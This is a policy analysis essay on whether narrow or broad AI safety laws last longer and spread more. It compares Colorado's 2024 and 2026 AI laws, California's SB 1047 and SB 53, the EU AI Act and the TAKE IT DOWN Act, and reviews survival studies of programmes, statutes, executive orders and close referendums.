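# How the breadth of AI safety rules affects whether they last and spread

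## The question and the AI laws behind it

Governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence at a growing rate. In the United States, most of this activity is in the states. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) counts one AI law passed by state legislatures in 2016 and 131 in 2024. These rules vary in breadth (how many companies and kinds of harm they cover, and how heavy their duties are). Some people who work on AI policy think breadth affects durability, meaning whether a rule stays in force, keeps its main duties and has officials who enforce it. They disagree about whether broader rules are more or less durable.

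The question arises from what happened to two state AI laws. In 2024 Colorado enacted a broad law on high-risk systems, meaning AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The replacement is narrower, according to a law firm's client note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In 2025 California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, which applies only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models and concerns catastrophic risks. It requires those developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). SB 53 is in force, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

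Two cases are too few to show how breadth affects whether a law lasts, and these two differ in much besides breadth. Employers, lenders and landlords had reason to fight Colorado's law, while in California a few large AI developers did. Industry lobbying also weakened SB 53 before it passed, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Those concessions left opponents less to attack. SB 53 is also barely a year old, so there has been little time to see whether it will last.

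Colorado may not have retreated from breadth in every sense. Its new law still covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. The state dropped the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of care, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey of the year's state laws by Engine, a startup advocacy group. These facts could also support the conclusion that light duties last, however many sectors they cover.

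### How a rule can end or weaken

Repeal is the clearest way for a law to end, but it can be hard to distinguish from revision. In *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly writes that the new act "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions. A researcher counting repeals would record that the law ended, while one asking whether Colorado regulates automated decisions about jobs and loans would record that it survived with lighter duties.

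Many rules are diluted, which here means weakened without being repealed. A legislature can amend a law, add exemptions or delay its start. In 2026 the European Union delayed part of its AI Act, the 2024 law that sorts AI applications into tiers of risk. Gaikwad and colleagues note that an amending regulation deferred the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A legislature can also withdraw funding, as Congress did in 1995 when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 for independent technical advice.

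Officials can also decline to enforce a law without changing its text. After a federal lawsuit challenged Colorado's original law, the state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it in the summer of 2026 while the replacement was pending, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Courts can strike down a law or suspend it while a lawsuit is pending. A facial challenge seeks to void a law in all or most of its applications, so a successful one can end the law. If a company challenges the law only as applied to itself, it may win while everyone else's duties remain in place.

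The last route is preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. Congress has not preempted state AI laws. A ten-year moratorium on enforcing them was removed from a budget bill in 2025, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, as Engine recounts. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and pressed agencies to withhold some broadband money from those states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the lawsuits and lost funding can make the law more expensive to keep.

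Bills that never become law are evidence about passage, not durability. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 before it passed, and in 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a children's chatbot bill. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that he objected that the bill was broad enough to risk a total ban on minors' use of the products. If breadth keeps many bills from passing, the broad laws that do pass probably had unusually strong support, and that support, rather than their breadth, may be why they last.

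### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

How easily a government can undo a rule depends partly on the rule's legal form.

| Form | Who makes it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, usually with a governor's or president's signature | Another statute, or a court ruling |
| Agency rule | An agency, under powers that a statute gives it | Usually a new public proposal, a round of comments and reasons that a court can review; a statute or court ruling also works |
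| Executive order | A president or governor | A new order from the same office; a statute or court ruling also works |
| Policy statement | An agency or official | A change of policy by that agency or official |

Legislatures often write laws in general terms and leave the detail to agencies, which "turn broad statutes into specific rules" (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Most US federal agencies must post their proposals and the comments they receive. That record helps a rule survive in court, and an agency that later wants to withdraw the rule generally has to build a new one.

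One law can contain several of these forms. Colorado's new statute directs the attorney general to write rules on what companies must disclose after an adverse decision. In a cover letter to the draft rules, his department promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. The Chamber wanted the leniency in the rule itself, where it would be binding, which is also why advocates of regulation want duties in a statute.

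Executive orders are the easiest AI rules to undo. President Biden's order on AI ended within the first week of the next administration. But executive orders can take effect quickly. In California, Moses explains, a new statute usually takes effect the following January, and anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. Governor Newsom used an executive order in September 2026 to speed up the state's laws on AI audits.

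Legislatures can sometimes undo a statute quickly, however. Colorado's replacement bill entered the Senate on 1 May 2026, passed by votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, though lawmakers had been trying to revise the old law since 2024. Still, most of a statute's protection comes from legislators willing to defend it, and by May 2026 Colorado had very few.

### Three positions on what makes a rule last

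The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation*, a 2025 memo that Giulia Neaher wrote for the Washington think tank, argues for narrow rules. AI includes many methods and uses, from chatbots to tools for designing chemical compounds, and Neaher contends that one framework will not suit risks as different as mass unemployment and new bioweapons. Experts also disagree about whether human-level AI is close or a myth, so legislators have no agreed list of dangers to write into a single law. Neaher concludes that a patchwork of specific rules that legislators update regularly may work better than a comprehensive law, and that targeted bills are more likely to pass. The memo allows for a comprehensive federal law later, once the states have tried different approaches.

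Almost all of this concerns passing a law and fitting it to the technology, not whether the law survives. Regular updating can even make a law less likely to last, since legislators who keep rewriting a rule may remove its main duties. Two of the memo's examples have changed since it was written. Neaher noted that a senior European official had suggested postponing parts of the AI Act, and that postponement has since happened. Neaher also listed Colorado's law among the state experiments that could inform a federal one, but Colorado never implemented it, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* (2026), so it produced no results about how such a law works.

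The opposite view is that broad rules last because more people come to depend on them. The closest named source for this view is the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who wrote the brief *How Policymakers Can Craft Measures That Endure and Build Political Power* (2020) for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Hertel-Fernandez argues that policies are more likely to endure, and to make further legislation possible, if they are designed with policy feedback in mind. Policy feedback is the effect of a law, once passed, on the groups, interests and opinions that later decide what happens to it. Hertel-Fernandez does not discuss AI or claim that broad laws last longer than narrow ones. That claim is an inference, based on the idea that a law protecting job applicants, tenants and borrowers has more potential defenders than a law about a few AI laboratories.

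Some AI advocates reason similarly about coalitions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents public worry about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance as a possible route to legislation on extreme risks. But a large coalition may agree on little. In *The Flood*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht judges the alliance that defeated the federal moratorium to be very good at mobilising against a policy but short of shared aims. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and welcomes the wider coalition, concedes in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that agreeing on what to oppose is easy and that the harder question is what the coalition's members want.

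Colorado is weaker evidence against this second position than it seems. No job applicant or borrower received anything under the 2024 law, so it had no beneficiaries to defend it, while businesses could foresee its costs.

The third position is that legal form matters more than breadth. Gaikwad and colleagues write that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". They compare duties that let a person contest an AI decision, and find that those in executive or administrative documents arrived quickly but were easy to revoke, while those in statutes were slow to arrive but durable. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, reaches a similar conclusion but warns that a hostile agency can stall a statute that depends on it for enforcement. The essay favours laws that provide a way round the agency. Under one federal bill, for example, a whistleblower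 could go to court if the Department of Labor had not decided their case within 180 days.

The evidence for the third position is a handful of cases, and some of them fit it badly. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems, and the inventories have lasted through changes of president. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people about AI, let them opt out, and give them human review and appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-out. All of these duties came from the executive branch, so legal form cannot explain why some survived and others did not. Nor can it explain the opening contrast between Colorado's 2024 law and California's SB 53, which are both state statutes.

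### The claims inside the case for narrow rules

The idea that narrow rules last and spread is really four claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that narrow rules provoke less opposition. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observes that comprehensive regulation draws organised opposition from the industries it affects, but compares it with founding new government institutes, not with passing narrower laws. One of Leicht's main examples, SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, fits the claim poorly. Its coverage was narrow, applying to developers of the most powerful models, yet its critics kept opposing it even after substantial concessions. Its duties were heavy: safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly.

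Another claim is that narrow rules survive court challenges better. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their broad scope could deter parody and satire. Both laws had a narrow subject, but their wording covered too much speech, which suggests that the claim holds, if at all, for only some kinds of breadth. The kind of power a law grants may also matter. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a comparison of misinformation rules around the world, finds that laws letting officials decide what is true are especially open to constitutional challenge, with examples from India and Mongolia.

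The claim about copying has the most visible support. The Illinois law draws heavily on the California and New York ones, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But broad models also spread, at least as proposals. Neaher credits the EU's AI Act with inspiring a flurry of bills that sort AI by risk, and in 2026 New York's Senate passed a bill that follows the pattern of Colorado's original law. Whether the narrow model spreads better depends on whether one counts bills or enacted laws. Showing that it does also requires evidence of diffusion, meaning that the earlier law influenced the later one and the two states did not simply react to the same events.

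The last claim is that legislators can widen a narrow rule later. Supporters of SB 53 tend to defend it this way. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point. Illinois has already gone further than California by requiring outside audits. Leicht, writing about age limits for chatbots in *AI & Child Safety*, doubts that widening follows by default. Leicht argues that a narrow fix uses up the public attention that a larger reform would need, and that AI developers favour narrow fixes partly for that reason.

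## What makes a rule narrow or broad

All four claims depend on what "narrow" means, and people use the word differently. People who call Colorado's replacement law narrower are mostly describing its lighter duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls that bill "much narrower than its predecessor", the vetoed SB 1047, though both bills use the same computing-power threshold. There too, the largest cut was to companies' duties.

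Breadth is easier to test when split into five measures: who the rule covers, which harms or sectors it concerns, how demanding its duties are, how open its wording is, and how many separate policies it bundles. A legislature can change any one of these and leave the others roughly the same.

### Five measures of breadth

Coverage is the number and variety of people and companies that have duties under a rule. Colorado's 2024 AI law and its replacement show that coverage can widen while the duties shrink. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a bank complied automatically if its regulators examined it under AI guidance at least as demanding as the act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the replacement eliminated some exemptions for federally regulated companies, which brings more businesses under the law. Coverage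 widened only partly, since Holland & Knight's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* lists new accommodations for health organisations, insurers and creditors. The accommodation for creditors is modest, because a lender can use the notice it already sends under federal credit law only if that notice contains what Colorado requires.

A rule can cover many people but only one harm. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 applies to anyone who posts images online and to most platforms that host them, but only when someone publishes an intimate image without the consent of the person shown. The harms a rule covers can also vary independently of the sectors it covers. Colorado's 2024 law aimed its heaviest duties at one harm, algorithmic discrimination, in eight sectors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) dropped the duties about discrimination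 and kept every sector except legal services.

Two rules can cover much the same companies but differ in how much they require. SB 1047 and SB 53 both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that legislators passed, required a developer to write a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down before training began. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one, and had to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets large developers design their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they publish. It also gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, compared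 with 72 hours under SB 1047.

SB 53 also has smaller penalties than SB 1047, capped at $1 million per violation. For a training run that cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to $30 million for a later one.

Openness of wording is how much a text leaves for officials, courts or later events to settle. California's SB 1047 listed particular catastrophes and added other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It used the phrase "mass casualties" without defining it, and it required a state agency to revise the computing threshold every year. SB 53 covers the same subject in less open wording. Its list is closed, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion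 in damage. The Department of Technology can recommend a new computing threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it.

Bundling is the number of policies in one law that could each stand alone. SB 1047 combined five: duties on developers, customer checks by the owners of large computing clusters, whistleblower protections, a new Board of Frontier Models, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. CalCompute broadened the bill in this respect without placing a duty on any AI company. SB 53 kept CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but dropped the board and the customer checks.

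### Strictness, length, vagueness and importance

Strictness, meaning how few excuses a rule allows and how severely it punishes, is one of several properties of laws that are easy to confuse with breadth. A ban on publishing fake nude images of real people could carry a prison sentence and still be narrow, because people who were not going to publish one don't have to do anything to comply. A disclosure duty can be mild and still apply to thousands of firms. Colorado's 2024 law included a disclosure duty, which required businesses whose AI systems were meant to interact with consumers to tell them that they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious. Strictness overlaps with how demanding a rule's duties are, but demandingness is about how much work it takes to comply.

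A law's length is a poor guide to its breadth, because drafters often add text to narrow it. Colorado's 2024 act had 26 pages, about five of which were exemptions and limits. Elsewhere, the act excluded calculators, spell-checkers and AI-enabled video games, unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision about someone.

Vague wording leaves people unsure whether a rule applies to them. Wording can be open, meaning that the rule's reach can change later, without being vague. If an agency resets a computing threshold each January, the rule's reach can change without a vote in the legislature, but a developer can look up the current number at any time. "Reasonable care" is both open and somewhat vague, because a developer may not learn what it means until a court decides.

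A rule's breadth is also separate from its importance. SB 53 covers few companies, but it addresses disasters that could kill dozens of people. A state law requiring a notice on every customer-service chatbot would be broad but could change very little.

### Six AI rules compared

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether photographs or AI-made forgeries. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Platforms that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The act places no duties on companies for building image generators.

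Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans a few uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring. It sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires labels on some AI-generated content, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. By default it treats a model as posing systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that regulators can also consider other criteria, such as how many businesses use the model.

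The ratings are judgements from the texts. Each is relative to the other five rules, and several could reasonably move by one level.

| Rule | Who is covered | Harms or sectors | Duties | Wording | Bundling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Low: developers spending over $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, plus large computing clusters | Low: mass casualties, very costly attacks and comparable disasters | High: testing, shutdown, yearly audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | High: a catch-all harm, "reasonable care", a threshold that an agency resets | High: five policies, including a new board |
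| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Low: developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Low: three kinds of catastrophic incident | Low: publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Low: numerical thresholds and a closed list of risks | Medium: disclosure and reporting, whistleblower protection, CalCompute |
| Colorado's 2024 law | High: businesses that make or use high-risk systems, with fewer duties for some small users | Medium: mainly one harm, in eight sectors | High: reasonable care, risk programmes, yearly impact assessments | Medium: "reasonable care", but a fixed list of sectors | Low: one scheme plus a notice that consumers are dealing with AI |
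| Colorado's 2026 law | High: similar businesses, with fewer exemptions for federally regulated ones | Medium: important decisions in seven sectors | Medium: notices, explanations, data correction, human review | Medium: a fixed list of sectors, with details left to the attorney general | Low: one scheme |
| EU AI Act (2024 text) | High: makers, importers, sellers and professional users, including some outside the EU | High: health, safety and fundamental rights in much of the economy | High: bans and checks before sale, though most AI systems face few duties | High: the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses | High: bans, high-risk rules, labels, rules for general-purpose models |
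| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US, 2025) | High: anyone who posts images, and most platforms that host them | Low: one harm | Medium: removal within 48 hours of a request | Medium: defined images, but courts must judge what is of public concern | Low: a criminal ban and a removal duty |

SB 53 is narrow on almost every measure, and the EU AI Act is broad on almost every measure. The other rules in the table are mixed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers few harms but probably applies to more people than any other American rule in the table. SB 1047 is narrow on the two measures that concern its target and broad on the other three.

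Colorado's two laws differ in only one rating, the one for duties. The three-level scale is too coarse to show some smaller changes, which made the law narrower in some ways and broader in others. The 2024 law applied to AI output that assisted a decision and could alter it. The 2026 law is narrower in that the output must actually affect the outcome. But it is broader in covering any technology, including non-AI technology, that uses computation on personal data to produce a score, a ranking or similar output for a decision about someone. An old-fashioned credit formula could therefore fall under it.

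### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Michigan Public (2024) reported that people saw the bill as a possible blueprint for national legislation.

The technology industry campaigned against the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher whose startup had raised $230 million, wrote that it was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Wiener replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one (adapting an existing model with further training), so most startups would be exempt. He was defending the bill's choice of which companies to cover, and did not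 answer objections to what those companies would have to do.

Not every developer opposed the bill. Anthropic, which would have been subject to it, concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous" (quoted in West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). A promise to spare startups does not address ambiguous wording either.

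Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He thought its coverage was too narrow in one respect, because it looked only at the largest models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that this focus could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so.

Newsom also thought the bill was too broad. He wrote that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The two complaints are compatible because he could want a law that covered more models but only in their riskier uses.

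News outlets gave conflicting accounts of why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Fortune reported that he found the bill too broad, while the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) led its account of his reasons with the bill's focus on large models alone. JURIST ran the headline *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) above an article that begins by explaining that he found the bill "insufficiently broad". A researcher who sorted failed bills by their press coverage could therefore classify SB 1047 as either too broad or too narrow.

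Newsom's alternative to SB 1047 complicates the case for narrow rules. According to Fortune, he wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings and critical decisions. Colorado had enacted a roughly similar law a few months earlier, and it became the standard example of a broad AI law that failed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized this approach for a different reason in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that if developers build dangerous systems, a government cannot enforce limits on how people use them, so the duties have to apply during development.

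Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" has some merit, because SB 1047 regulated a model whatever people used it for. But he overstated the burden, since the bill's duties concerned the risk of catastrophe and a developer did not have to certify each ordinary use separately. The bill partly met his other demand, that regulation keep pace with the technology, through the yearly review of its computing threshold. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost requirement for newly trained models, so it could not have extended the bill to the cheap, specialised models that worried him.

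SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, suggests that the earlier bill's narrow coverage was not his main objection. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and reserved most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It dropped the training-cost requirement, so smaller developers above the threshold have some basic duties, but it still excludes cheap, specialised models. Nor is it limited to high-risk uses. Newsom nonetheless presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

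The duties changed most. SB 53 has no mandatory shutdown capability, no outside audits and no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Its wording is also tighter, and it creates no new board. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell from one pair of bills which changes won Newsom's signature. The committee also grouped different kinds of change under narrowing. Its list of 13 ways in which amendments had narrowed SB 53 itself included a higher revenue cut-off (coverage), an exemption for losses in share value (harms), the removal of audits (duties) and the loss of the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered (wording).

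Part of the explanation may be unrelated to breadth. Newsom objected in 2024 that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, then commissioned a working group, with Li among its leaders, whose June 2025 report supplied many of SB 53's ideas. Anthropic supported the new bill outright, although several business groups still opposed it or wanted amendments. A veto message is also a public justification, so it may not give all of a governor's reasons, and Newsom's opened by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The weight of the duties is the most likely single reason that SB 1047 failed, and its open wording plausibly contributed, but its coverage probably did not.

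### What a claim about narrow rules has to name

California and Colorado each replaced a failed measure with one that their governors and legislatures would accept. Both states lightened the duties but kept a similar basic target. This fits the idea that light duties help a rule more than small coverage does, but it is weak evidence about durability, because California's SB 1047 never became law and Colorado's new duties do not start until January 2027.

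The claim that narrow rules last is hard to test unless the person making it says how breadth is measured. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, is narrow if measured by the number of harms it covers, since it covers only one, but broad if measured by the number of people it protects and binds, since that includes almost everyone online. If the act is still in force in 2035, people who favour narrow rules and people who favour broad ones could both cite it as evidence for their view.

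## How long laws last, and whether breadth predicts it

Most laws last at least ten years, so if the TAKE IT DOWN Act is still in force in 2035, that alone will be little evidence that narrow rules last unusually long. Testing that requires knowing how often governments undo rules in general. Researchers have estimated this for federal programmes, major acts of Congress, executive orders and state ballot measures. None of these studies was designed to test breadth, but a few measured something close to it.

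### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that a government repeals or alters a rule during a year, given that the rule was still in force when the year began. A law repealed in its third year is not counted in the fourth. Medical researchers commonly use this method, called survival analysis, to study how long patients live after a treatment.

To last ten years, a law has to get through each of the ten in turn, so its chances multiply. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second and so on, the share of laws that survive t years is:

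S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

If programmes face a constant 4.5% risk each year of being changed or ended, about 63% will be unaltered after ten years (0.955^10 ≈ 0.63). If broad programmes had twice that risk, 9% a year, about 39% of them would be unaltered. The 9% is hypothetical, since no study has estimated a separate risk for broad rules.

| Yearly hazard | Surviving 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
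|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 4.5% | 96% | 87% | 63% | 40% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 39% | 15% |

After one year, a doubled hazard is hard to see. After ten it is obvious.

### Federal programmes

The 4.5% figure comes from a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which covered 2,059 US federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, described the results in a Niskanen Center podcast interview. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. About 15% of programmes ended within twenty years. Programmes that survived their first decade were much more likely to continue unaltered.

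If programmes faced a constant 1% risk of ending each year, about 18% would end within twenty years. For the total to be 15%, the risk has to fall to roughly 0.6% a year in the second decade. This estimate is approximate because the published figures are rounded, but it fits Patashnik's account of a vulnerable first decade.

The difference between 4.5% and 1% matters more for the argument about breadth. At these rates, about 90% of programmes still exist after ten years, but only 63% are unaltered. Narrow rules could be more likely than broad ones to survive but also more likely to be altered, or the reverse. An altered programme has not necessarily been weakened, since strengthening it also counts as an alteration.

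The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, shows how much a law's apparent durability can depend on how it is measured. The act has survived years of repeal attempts. But Patashnik points out that Congress removed the act's tax on expensive health plans and its cost-control board, and lawmakers also cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero.

Measuring durability by counting alterations makes bundled laws look more fragile than narrow ones, even when each of their policies is just as durable. Suppose a law contains five separate policies, as California's SB 1047 would have, and each has an independent 2% chance of repeal per year. The chance that at least one is repealed in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. After ten years, only 36% of such laws would be intact, compared with 82% of single-policy laws at the same risk. However, the bundled laws would be much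 less likely to be repealed completely.

Patashnik sees some evidence that larger programmes outlast very small ones, other things being equal. This counts against the view that narrow rules last, but size here mostly means how many people receive something, and a safety rule usually hands nothing out. How a programme is funded may also matter. Stuart Kasdin, interviewed in the same podcast, found that programmes run through the tax code or as entitlements (benefits that everyone who qualifies receives) are more likely to survive, while health and social welfare programmes are less likely to. AI safety rules have no close equivalent to an entitlement.

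### Major acts of Congress

Studies of major laws mostly use politics to explain how long they last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why later Congresses amend some significant laws and leave others alone. Laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. Divided party control of the branches of government and the ideological distance between the House and Senate, both measured when a law passed, affected its chance of being amended. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also affected that chance.

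One of those features is complexity. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) summarises the argument that complex laws are more likely to change because legislators are less certain at the outset what the laws will do. This gives some support to the case for narrow rules, but only if broader rules are more complex. A short ban that applies to everyone may be simple, while California's SB 53 covers only a few companies and is fairly complex.

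Outright repeal is much rarer than amendment. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Birkhead and Ragusa (2015) searched for every major repeal from 1877 to 2012 and found 89, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No official list of repeals exists, so they worked from old newspapers and reference books. They then modelled how long laws lasted before repeal.

Party strength had the largest effects on repeal. Repeals were most likely when the majority was ideologically united and had recently come to power after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthened the other's effect. The model in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) implies that when Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity raised the probability of repeal by 208%. For a majority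 that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, more unity made no difference. Congress was also especially likely to repeal tax laws, and it often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

A chart in The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress* shows that the hazard for landmark laws since the 1950s rises for up to five Congresses, or ten years. Patashnik's vulnerable first decade might suggest instead that the hazard starts high and falls. A plausible reason for the rise is that a law's opponents need time to win elections. The first year or two are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the decade.

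Repeal is hard partly because there is little to bargain over. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that the sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority, while a repeal offers a choice between the law and whatever came before it. He and Birkhead sorted sixty years of bills in Congress into five types, and repeals were the least likely to pass. Colorado's legislators avoided this difficulty in 2026 by writing a replacement, which gave both sides terms to negotiate.

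Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. This weakens the argument that narrow rules last because they fit the problem better. A united majority with many grievances can still repeal a well-designed law.

Maltzman and Shipan found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable, yet Patashnik reports that Ragusa and Birkhead found more repeals among laws that one party passed alone. These findings seem to conflict but may be compatible, because the first concerns amendment and the second concerns repeal. Legislators who compromised on a law might keep adjusting it without wanting to abolish it, whereas a party that had no part in a law may want to repeal it. A comparison of AI laws therefore needs to separate breadth from party support. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act addresses a single harm, but it also passed almost unanimously. If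 it lasts, that may have more to do with the vote than with its narrow scope.

### Executive orders

Executive orders are easier to revoke than statutes, but presidents leave most of them in place. Lowande and Poznansky examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of them, excluding ceremonial orders such as those closing offices for a holiday. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the presidential term after the one in which it was signed. Spread evenly over four years, that is about 3% a year, roughly three times the rate at which federal programmes ended in their first decade. The comparison is loose, because programmes and orders do different things, but it is consistent with the view that legal form affects how long a rule lasts.

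Lowande and Poznansky focused mainly on orders whose results are hard to reverse. They included an order if it released government property or information, physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or staff to a particular purpose. For example, President Biden paused construction of President Trump's border wall in 2021, but miles of barrier still stand. About 41% of orders met the definition, and presidents eventually revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others.

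Some of that gap could reflect politics, so the researchers also estimated the chance of revocation in the next term while accounting for who held power. The hard-to-reverse orders were still about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked. Among all orders, revocation was about 4.5 points more likely when the successor came from the opposing party, and about 3 points more likely when the order had been signed under one-party government. Both effects came largely from easy-to-reverse orders, although for a change of party, the difference between easy- and hard-to-reverse orders was uncertain.

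Some rules may last because their effects are hard to reverse, although this evidence doesn't test whether breadth matters. For example, an order that sells one building is almost impossible to undo, while the next president can cancel a broader order that sets rules for selling buildings with a signature. A researcher who compared only the breadth of the two orders would wrongly conclude that the first lasted because it was narrow, when it lasted because the building had been sold.

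Most AI rules would fall into the easy-to-reverse group, since they govern how companies or agencies behave in future. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, consisted largely of instructions to agencies. A public computing cluster like the one planned under SB 53 would be harder to reverse once the state had built it.

Lowande and Poznansky's survival models gave different answers when they changed technical details, so they preferred a simpler model of the next presidential term. For the same reason, all of these studies' estimates of how one feature affects a rule's lifespan deserve some caution.

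### Close referendums

All these studies compare laws that passed, so they cannot show what would have happened if a law had failed. A later legislature might have adopted it anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem by studying state referendums that narrowly passed or failed. His dataset covers more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*.

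Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. He compared measures that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A measure that gets 50.4% of the vote usually becomes law and one that gets 49.6% does not, yet the two had nearly the same support, and rain on election day might have reversed either result. If the narrow winners are much more likely to be in force decades later, passing the vote probably caused the difference.

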